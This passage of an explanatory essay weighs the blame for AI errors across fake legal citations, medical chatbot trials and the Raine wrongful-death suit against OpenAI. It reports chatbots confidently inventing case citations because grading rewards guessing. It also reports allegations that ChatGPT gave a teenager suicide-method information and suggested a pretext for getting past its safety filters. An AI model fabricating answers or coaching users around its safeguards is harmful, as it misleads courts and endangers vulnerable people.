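Fortune (2026) concluded from cases like these, and from a study of invented references in biomedical papers, that experts are no less likely than others to be duped. The court database can't support that conclusion. To compare lawyers with other people, we would need to know how many filings each group prepared with AI. If lawyers prepared ten times as many, their 587 cases would mean they were much more careful. For the same reason, the total doesn't show how common bad filings are. Four hundred in a quarter would be 4% of 10,000 filings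 made with AI, but 0.4% of 100,000.

The database also misses every fake citation that nobody noticed. According to Charlotin's notes, *AI Hallucination Cases* covers only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and generally found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. In both *Mata* and the Sullivan & Cromwell case, the other side's lawyers spotted the errors, a check that is missing when neither side has a lawyer.

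Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a first attempt to measure AI use in state trial courts. Stanford researchers estimated that more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined in Santa Clara County, California, showed signs of AI drafting, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar share for San Francisco. Both figures exclude debt collection cases. They are also uncertain, because one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. Even exact figures for two counties could not be used to convert the counts in a worldwide database into a rate.

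Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more rulings. In the spring, for example, he described a plateau of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, fewer than he now lists for the first quarter. But if AI drafting is spreading while the number of cases is flat or falling, the share of AI-assisted filings that get someone into trouble is probably shrinking. Robert reports that Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Lawyers and litigants may also have become more careful, but if he is right, that reduced the harm less than changes to the product did.

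### Why language models invent cases

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both rounds of training. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

In the first round of training, a model learns to imitate the statistical patterns of its training text. It can learn the rules behind some facts, such as spelling, but it can only memorise birthdays because they follow no rule. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

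Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a test set in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible errors. Use the model to sort them by labelling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If *m* is the share of statements that it sorts wrongly, then the share of errors in the text it writes is at least

2*m* − (number of true statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − *δ*

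where *δ* measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and is usually small after the first round of training. The middle term is also small for birthdays, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. A model that sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly will therefore write false ones nearly 20% of the time or more.

No rule connects the names of the parties to the volume and page where a decision appears, just as no rule connects a person's name to their birthday, and many decisions are obscure. But citations follow a very regular format, so a model can easily produce a convincing one for a case that never happened.

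Not every chatbot has to hallucinate. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never invent anything, but it would be useless. The second round of training could teach a model to give that reply when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training often fails to do so because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

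Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. Guessing never lowers the model's score, however unsure it is.

Kalai and colleagues would instead tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence *p* then expects to score

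*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so guessing raises the average score only above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The average scores are then as follows.

| Chance of being right | Ordinary grading | With a 3-point penalty | "I don't know" |
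|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on what the answer is for. A model that does not answer at 60% confidence withholds many correct answers, which would be annoying in a pub quiz but sensible in a court filing. A company that sells a legal research product knows that its customers use it to prepare court filings.

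The paper partly excuses developers because the grading problem is collective. If only one company trained its model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain, that model would fall behind on the tests that buyers and journalists use to compare products. But the companies choose which scores to advertise and what to reward in training, and users can't change either.

### Whose job is it to check?

American courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the filing's legal arguments have a proper basis. The rule long predates chatbots and also applies when the help comes from a person. LoDuca never used ChatGPT for the *Mata* filing. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and did not read the cases. He would have broken the same duty if Schwartz had invented them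 himself.

It makes sense to put this duty on the signer, because the judge and the opposing party rely on the signature and only the signer decides what goes into the document. Checking whether a case exists is also quick. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a free tool that looks up a citation and shows the decision.

Critics of the design reply that a chatbot's fluent, confident style invites trust and hides which parts need checking. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) says the basic user experience encourages people to assume that polished answers are correct. An invented case looks just like a real one, so a lawyer with 30 citations has to check all 30 to find the two bad ones, which can use up the time the tool was supposed to save.

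Several experiments described by Scientific American support the critics. In one, participants classified images with advice that was right only half the time. Among those who believed the advice came from AI, people who liked the technology did worse than people who didn't. This difference didn't appear when participants believed the advice came from humans. In another experiment, cash rewards and immediate feedback made people less likely to defer to faulty AI, but didn't eliminate the problem.

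Warnings have mixed results. Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. Students who heard the warning about sources checked the summaries more often, but the warning about maths had no significant effect. Some students already trusted ChatGPT's maths, and others said the time limit kept them from checking it. Lawyers risk their careers, unlike students in a laboratory, so they may respond more strongly to warnings, though they also work to deadlines.

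Some evidence favours the courts. Axios mentions a March 2026 paper which found that service workers neglected to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Judges do pay attention, and sanctions give lawyers a reason to check. But the sanctions are often mild. Of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, Vaquill found that only 158 included a dollar figure above $1, with a median of $3,000, and 116 included a professional sanction. One lawyer in Alabama promised not to repeat the mistake, then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

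The two positions are compatible because the maker and the user can both be at fault. Even if the lawyer should have checked the citations, a feasible design change might also have prevented the harm.

### What better tools can and cannot catch

A design change could catch wholly invented cases, because ordinary software can check whether a citation leads to a real decision. Since 2024 the Free Law Project has let developers check citations automatically against the more than 18 million citations in its collection, and users can now connect several popular AI assistants to its database to look up cases. Makers of legal software could have it run this check before showing an answer and mark any citation it couldn't find.

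Searching a database reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues point out that if the search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still rewards the model for guessing. In *Farris*, an April 2026 case, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. The appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

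Only 117 of the 587 entries in Vaquill's database name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or one of its underlying models, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. The database gives no hallucination rate for CoCounsel or any other product, and nobody knows how many correct citations these products supplied, so we can't infer from the counts that the legal products are safer than ChatGPT, or by how much.

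A lookup also misses subtler mistakes. A real case may not support the point a lawyer cites it for, or a later court may have overturned it. Hicks describes recent research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Commercial databases can flag an overturned case, but only a careful reader will notice that a real case has been misdescribed, and a lawyer must know the client to see that a concession was a mistake.

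As tools improve, the remaining errors become harder to find, and users have less reason to look for them. Suppose a tool invents one citation in five. A lawyer who checks ten will find about two bad ones and stay suspicious. If the tool gets one in 500 wrong, the lawyer might check 50 briefs of ten citations each before finding an error, and many lawyers would stop checking long before that. There would be far fewer bad filings, but whether lawyers kept checking would depend more on discipline and less on their experience of finding errors.

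People without a lawyer are in a worse position. They can use the free lookup tool, but they may not know that it exists or that chatbots invent cases, and they may be unable to tell whether a real decision supports their argument. Many turn to a chatbot because they can't get a lawyer. Rule 11 covers unrepresented parties, so the courts' rule applies to them too, even though they can't be assumed to be good at checking citations.

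### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, proposed to write the professional's responsibility into federal law. Her *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would have made AI developers immune from civil lawsuits over their products' errors when a "learned professional", such as a lawyer or doctor, used the product to serve a client. VentureBeat (2025) described it as the first stand-alone bill to both shield AI developers from liability and require them to be transparent.

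To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a model card and the model specification before releasing the product. The model card describes the sources of the training data, the test results, the intended uses and the limitations. The specification includes the system prompt and the instructions given to people who rate the model's answers. The developer could have withheld only trade secrets unrelated to safety. It would also have had to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures, and update everything within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. A developer could still have been sued for recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

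*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, argued that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. Lummis said the bill was not "blanket immunity" and that professionals would still be responsible for their advice. The disclosure rules are the best part of this proposal, because a lawyer deciding how much checking is reasonable needs to know how a tool tends to fail, and the developer is usually the first to find out.

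The immunity is harder to justify. Lawyers already have a duty to check their citations, and Castel enforced it without any law protecting OpenAI. Under the bill, a company could have disclosed that its product sometimes invents cases, chosen not to add an automatic lookup, and kept its immunity unless a court considered that decision reckless. A client who lost a good claim as a result could have sued only the lawyer. The Boston University experiment suggests that disclosing a fault protects people less than fixing it.

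The definition of a learned professional could also have caused trouble, because it covers only someone who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". A client could argue that a lawyer who pasted in ChatGPT's citations without reading them had exercised no judgment, and that the developer therefore had no immunity. On that reading, the developer would have been unprotected in cases like *Mata*, where the professional was most clearly to blame.

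People who represent themselves in court account for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database, and the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* would not protect developers from their claims. That limit is sensible because a licence to practise is some evidence that a person can check the work. In April 2026, AIP's page on the bill listed no co-sponsors and no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse when the new Congress takes over in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

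## Patients who ask chatbots for medical advice

Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache may have to decide within the hour whether to go to hospital, and cannot check the answer as quickly as a lawyer can look up a citation in a free database. But medicine offers better evidence about blame than the courts do, because researchers have measured how the same models perform with and without ordinary people using them. If a model does well alone but badly when the public uses it, the problem appears to be the users' lack of skill rather than the model.

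### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of an illness and asked them to imagine being the patient. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

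Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based that choice on. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group between August and October 2024. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

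On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

Choosing the right level of care matters more than identifying the disease, because a patient can go to the emergency department without knowing what the disease is called. The chatbots made no measurable difference to this choice. Across all four groups, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models alone recommended the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average. Llama 3 did so in 48.8%, not significantly better than the people using it. A patient who described everything perfectly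 and did exactly what Llama 3 recommended would still have chosen wrongly about half the time, and those errors would not be the patient's fault.

The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a written scenario. Real patients might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them worse. The three models date from 2024, and all three companies have since released stronger ones.

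### Where the conversations broke down

The researchers also checked which conditions the chatbots mentioned while talking to users.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Recommended the right level of care when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

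On average, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the chatbots' replies. It fell by at least another 34 points between those replies and the users' final answers.

Missing information partly explains why the chatbots' suggestions got worse. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out relevant details, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any more symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could answer. One person seems to have held information back on purpose to test the chatbot.

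A doctor would have asked for the details the patient left out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new patients at an outpatient clinic. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched their final diagnosis. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so it is unreasonable to expect even a careful patient to volunteer all of them.

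*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the models had enough knowledge to ask further questions, but that asking was not one of their objectives. Learning to continue a text does not teach a model to identify what is missing from it, and later training that rewards answers people like may favour answers that look complete over further questions.

Other failures had little to do with missing information. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the chatbot recommended calling a partial American phone number and then Australia's emergency line, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK.

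Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, about half or more of the users left it out of their final answers. Much of the chatbots' advice was wrong, so these omissions don't show that users simply ignored good advice. The average conversation mentioned 2.21 conditions, only 34% of them relevant. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average, 38.7% of them relevant, which is little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random, because choosing well would have required the medical knowledge they were asking the chatbot for.

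### Should users learn more, or should the product change?

Patients who leave out a symptom in good faith are a clear case of inexpert use, and one response is to train them. The technology site The Decoder reported the trial under a headline about a "human bottleneck". Knowledgeable people can get a lot out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to a model identified the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. That trial had no group without medical training, so we can't tell how much the students' knowledge contributed. Giving every patient a medical education isn't practical, so the effect of a short lesson matters more.

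*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 592 Australians who used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some watched an animation about ChatGPT's strengths and limits, some saw a version made of still images, and a control group saw neither. Participants then rated how willing they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). For riskier questions, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor, the average was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 in the images group and 2.42 in the animation group. Willingness to ask safer questions, such as what a blood test measures, hardly differed between groups.

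The lesson taught people to tell risky questions from safe ones, which is useful, but the trial measured their intentions, not what they do when they are ill. The lesson also made people less willing to ask chatbots about their symptoms, and the trial did not test whether they became better at asking. Asking less helps people if the chatbot would have given bad advice, but harms them if it would have sent them to hospital in time.

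The other response is that a product for the general public has failed if it works only for trained users. Bean and colleagues lean toward this view, writing on their project page that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". Adam Mahdi, the senior author, argued in a statement quoted by mivision (2026) that AI systems need rigorous testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

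Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. When the Oxford researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their success on a scenario also did not predict how well real people did on it. A company that tests its chatbot only on exam questions and simulated patients may sincerely believe that the public can use it safely.

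### User error in human-factors research

A similar question arose in aviation during the Second World War, when many American B-17 bombers crashed on landing. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis, who had joined an Army Air Force laboratory in 1942, noticed that the switches for the landing flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Alphonse Chapanis*, pilots under stress could easily confuse them.

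Chapanis also looked at the C-47, a plane whose two controls were further apart and worked in very different ways. Its pilots were not pulling up the wheels by mistake after landing, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). Chapanis attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the B-17's landing-gear lever and a wedge to its flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch, and the confusion almost disappeared.

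The B-17 pilots made a mistake even though they were trained professionals. Unless they were much more careless than the C-47 pilots, the controls explain why only they kept making it. Human-factors research, which Chapanis helped to found, treats user error as a rate that depends on the design and that engineers can measure and reduce. Chapanis later studied the keypads of telephone operators, who keyed numbers for a living. With two rows of five keys, they keyed a wrong digit in 13% of calls. He compared six arrangements and found that a three-by-three block with the zero to one side worked better.

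In this sense, the Oxford participants did make user errors, but we still need to know how often they would make them with a different chatbot. The comparison with the B-17 has limits, because a conversation can go wrong in more ways than a lever can. Unlike a pilot, who can't change cockpits in flight, a patient can also switch from the chatbot to the NHS website.

A trial in Germany comes close to testing how a tool's design affects its users' decisions. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people without professional medical training a real patient's description of symptoms. Participants decided whether the patient needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or only self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app built to assess symptoms, and decided again. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2%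 to 64.5% with Ada and stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT.

The researchers assigned people to the two products at random, so a lack of training can't explain why only one group improved. Participants saw ready-made answers, so they couldn't have spoiled the advice by leaving out a symptom. Ada may have done better because its advice was clearer or because it was more often right. The trial does not separate these explanations, but both are properties of the product.

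Some symptom apps are worse than Ada. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* and found that accuracy in choosing a level of care ranged from 11.5% to 90% for apps, 57.8% to 76% for language models, and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople.

### Chatbots that interview the patient

If patients leave things out because nobody asks, a chatbot that asks questions should do better. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. They randomly assigned each user to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini model. One let the user lead the conversation. Two covered the standard topics of a medical interview, such as when the symptoms began and what made them worse. The other two chose their own questions.

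Each chatbot listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the top five included the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a healthcare provider. The chatbots that interviewed the user were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy was 77.5% when the interview covered standard medical topics and 72.1% when the chatbot came up with its own questions, but this difference was not statistically significant.

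These users had no extra training, and the chatbots differed only in their written instructions, which a company can easily change. This is good evidence that better design can make up for what patients forget to mention. Breda and colleagues note that all the major consumer chatbots let the user lead the conversation by default.

The evidence is weaker on whether patients benefit. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong or misremembered. The researchers also scored the chatbot's list rather than the user's conclusion. The Oxford participants struggled to choose among about two suggestions, and a list of five could be even harder to use.

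Answering questions also takes time, and users may not seek out a chatbot that asks them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people tried one chatbot that asked for context and another that rarely did. They rated the first as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but were neutral about which they would prefer for a future search. A company that makes its chatbot ask for context may therefore improve its product without gaining many customers.

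Google has also tested a chatbot that takes medical histories from patients at a hospital. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules. They did step in to correct or add to up to six conversations. The researchers did not compare the chatbot with a human interviewer. The result is encouraging for clinics where a physician can watch, but a patient using a chatbot alone at home has nobody to correct it.

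### ChatGPT Health and newer models

Newer models do well when a researcher supplies the case. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten simulated patients. Both recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS's online symptom checker missed one. The models asked fewer follow-up questions than the NHS tool, which makes them quicker to use but would give a real patient fewer chances to mention something they had left out.

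In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product meant partly to advise people on how urgently they should see a clinician. Someone who asks it whether to go to hospital is using it as intended, so it would be odd to call the question misuse.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance. In 52% of its responses to emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. That figure comes from only four of the cases, two about an asthma attack and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a separate check, the product recognised strokes and other textbook emergencies every time.

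One of its safeguards was also inconsistent. In a case where a patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 versions. When the researchers added normal test results to the case, the banner appeared in none. No user could have guessed that mentioning normal results would remove it.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test was too artificial because its prompts required a single letter from A to D and did not allow clarifying questions. They ran the same four emergency cases through six general-purpose models and found that 17% of answers in the original format were not urgent enough. When the cases were written as a patient would write them and the models could answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. But all of those insufficiently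 urgent answers still told the patient to get help the same day, which counted as less urgent than going to the emergency department immediately.

The objection shows that the 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because the product was unavailable in their region. They also found that 60% of the free answers made more urgent care conditional on something the patient should check or report. A chatbot can sensibly tell someone with asthma to go to hospital if breathing becomes harder, but the patient then has to judge how bad it is. The Oxford participants tended to underestimate urgency, so conditional advice may be correct and still leave some people at home too long.

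Neither test involved members of the public, so neither shows whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed. No one appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with current models. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests, but were unsure whether users would benefit or the gap would simply become more obvious.

### A trial that varies both training and design

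To find out whether training or design matters more, researchers could vary both in one trial. Half of the participants would take a short lesson on using chatbots for health questions. Within each half, some would use an ordinary chatbot and others would use one that interviews them and ends with a single clear recommendation. A further group would manage without a chatbot. The main measure would be how many people chose the right level of care. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

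| | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 44% | 47% |
| Interviewing chatbot | 60% | 62% |

Here the new design adds 15 or 16 percentage points and the lesson only two or three, so companies should change the design. If the lesson instead raised the ordinary chatbot's result to 60% and the interview added little, the case for training users would be much stronger. Each might also help little without the other.

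Ayre and colleagues tested a lesson and Breda and colleagues tested interviews, but neither trial measured what people decided to do about their symptoms. A trial combining the lesson and the interview should measure those decisions. It should also count people who quit partway through the interview, because the chatbot can't help them if they stop answering. The lesson would need to be one that people would take outside an experiment, and Ayre and colleagues doubt that theirs would hold people's attention on social media.

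Even if the interview and the lesson worked equally well, the interview would be easier to deliver. A company can make it the default for all its users at once, but somebody would have to persuade each user to take a lesson. More training might also have reduced the B-17 crashes, but every new pilot would have needed it, whereas the wheel-shaped knob stayed on the lever for all of them.

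## The ChatGPT death lawsuits and the misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI answered in November that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death, if anything did. For more than half a century, American courts have been deciding when a manufacturer may blame a user, so the case tests OpenAI's claim against developed law. No judge or jury has yet decided what happened, so the claims below about ChatGPT's part in the death are allegations unless both sides accept them.

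### What the family alleges

Adam began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), his parents allege that his daily use rose from less than an hour in December to nearly four hours by March. They say ChatGPT became his confidant, gave him information about methods of suicide, and offered to help him write a note. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the original complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

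Much of the complaint is about decisions at OpenAI. The company sets out how ChatGPT should behave in written rules, which it has called the Model Spec since May 2024. The parents allege that the 2022 rules made ChatGPT refuse any discussion of suicide. In May 2024, five days before launching its GPT-4o model, OpenAI replaced them with an instruction to let users feel heard, point them to help, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

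The 2022 rule was narrower than the parents claim. The version they reproduce requires ChatGPT to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't necessarily include a user saying that he feels suicidal. Under the February 2025 rules, ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable self-harm". If the conversations went as the family describes, ChatGPT was breaking the rules in force at the time, so the rewriting of the rules can't be the whole explanation. This does little to help OpenAI, because a written rule doesn't protect users if the model doesn't follow it.

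The parents also criticise OpenAI's testing. Figures the company published later suggest it had tested GPT-4o mainly on single questions. On requests for self-harm instructions, the model scored 100% in those tests but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The longer test conversations may also have used harder requests, so length alone may not explain the drop. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" in long ones.

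Adam's parents allege that OpenAI's detection software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no safeguard then ended a conversation or alerted them.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in a court filing on 25 November 2025. Its central claim was that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company's lawyers wrote that Adam had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. They also wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it people around him ignored his cries for help.

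*OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong* (Tangermann) quotes OpenAI's passage about misuse. OpenAI attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, but only to "the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event". Defence lawyers routinely list every defence they might need, because they can lose the right to raise one later. The passage is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI believes than Tangermann's headline implies, but the company did choose to file it.

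OpenAI based its misuse defence partly on its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The company also argued that Adam deliberately got around its safety filters by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family has alleged that ChatGPT suggested a pretext that would allow it to answer him. If the transcripts confirm this, it will be hard to argue that he got around the filters alone.

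Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, found it amazing that OpenAI would accuse Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act."

OpenAI can cite the 100 directions to seek help as evidence that a safeguard worked many times, but the family can cite them as evidence that the system repeatedly detected a boy in danger and continued the conversation. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal to protect sensitive material, so outsiders could not check either account. In December it added that the family wanted only a select portion to stay sealed.

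### When misuse defeats a product claim

The Raines are suing OpenAI partly for negligence, which requires them to show that the company was careless. They also rely on *strict liability*, a rule California adopted in 1963, under which a manufacturer must pay for injuries its defective product causes even if it took all reasonable care.

California has two tests for a defective design, and the Raines invoke both. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Jurors can decide without expert testimony that a car shouldn't explode while idling at a stoplight. Ordinary people may not have equally settled expectations of a chatbot, since most had never used one before the end of 2022.

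Under the *risk-utility test*, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. A jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. Many states require the injured person to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. But in California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

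Both tests cover foreseeable use, and American courts once disagreed about whether that included accidents. In 1966 a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that General Motors had no duty to make a car safer in collisions, because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. The court reasoned that the company could also foresee people driving into lakes, but nobody expected it to fit cars with pontoons.

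Two years later another federal appeals court rejected this reasoning in *Larsen v. General Motors*. Erling Larsen had been in a head-on crash that drove the steering column of his Chevrolet Corvair back into his head. He claimed that a different design would have hurt him less, not that the column caused the crash. The court noted estimates that between a quarter and two thirds of all cars would at some point be in an accident that injured or killed someone. It reasoned that accidents this common are part of the environment a car has to work in, so the manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit the injuries, but need not build a car in which nobody can be hurt. Courts across the country came to follow *Larsen*.

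Foreseeability limits the misuse defence. California's standard instruction tells jurors that misuse defeats the claim only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Standing on a chair doesn't qualify because it is foreseeable, but using one to prop up a car might.

Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what the company pays. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a drunk driver who wasn't wearing a seat belt died after his car door flew open in a crash. California's supreme court held that juries could reduce damages for such a driver's own fault, even under strict liability. If a jury set the loss at $10 million and put 20% of the fault on the user, the company would owe $8 million.

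OpenAI's terms of use protect it less than its answer might suggest. A manufacturer in California generally can't use a contract to escape strict liability for a physical injury, and a minor can usually cancel a contract. The app's age classification also weakens the age requirement. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that several states, in a lawsuit of their own, point out that OpenAI classified the app as 12+ or 13+.

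### Suicidal users and foreseeability

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. Roughly one American adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product used by hundreds of millions of people will have many suicidal users. But the figure matters to the misuse defence because it shows that such use is predictable. Crashes are a small part of driving, yet *Larsen* required carmakers to plan for them because they were certain to happen to someone. Likewise, a use that occurs more than a million times a week isn't extraordinary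 in the sense of the jury instruction.

OpenAI published its estimate six months after Adam died, so a court will want to know what the company could have foreseen before his death. OpenAI's own rules and software count against it, because they show it anticipated that suicidal people would use ChatGPT. Its terms forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm, its Model Spec set out how the model should answer suicidal users, and its software scanned messages for signs that a user was suicidal.

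OpenAI could reply that it foresaw suicidal users but not one who would work around the filters so persistently. That is a better argument, although a determined teenager isn't very surprising either. On the evidence so far, "unforeseeable use" is OpenAI's weakest defence. Its stronger defences are that the design was reasonable, that ChatGPT did not cause the death, and that a chatbot's answers are not a product.

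### How training produces flattery

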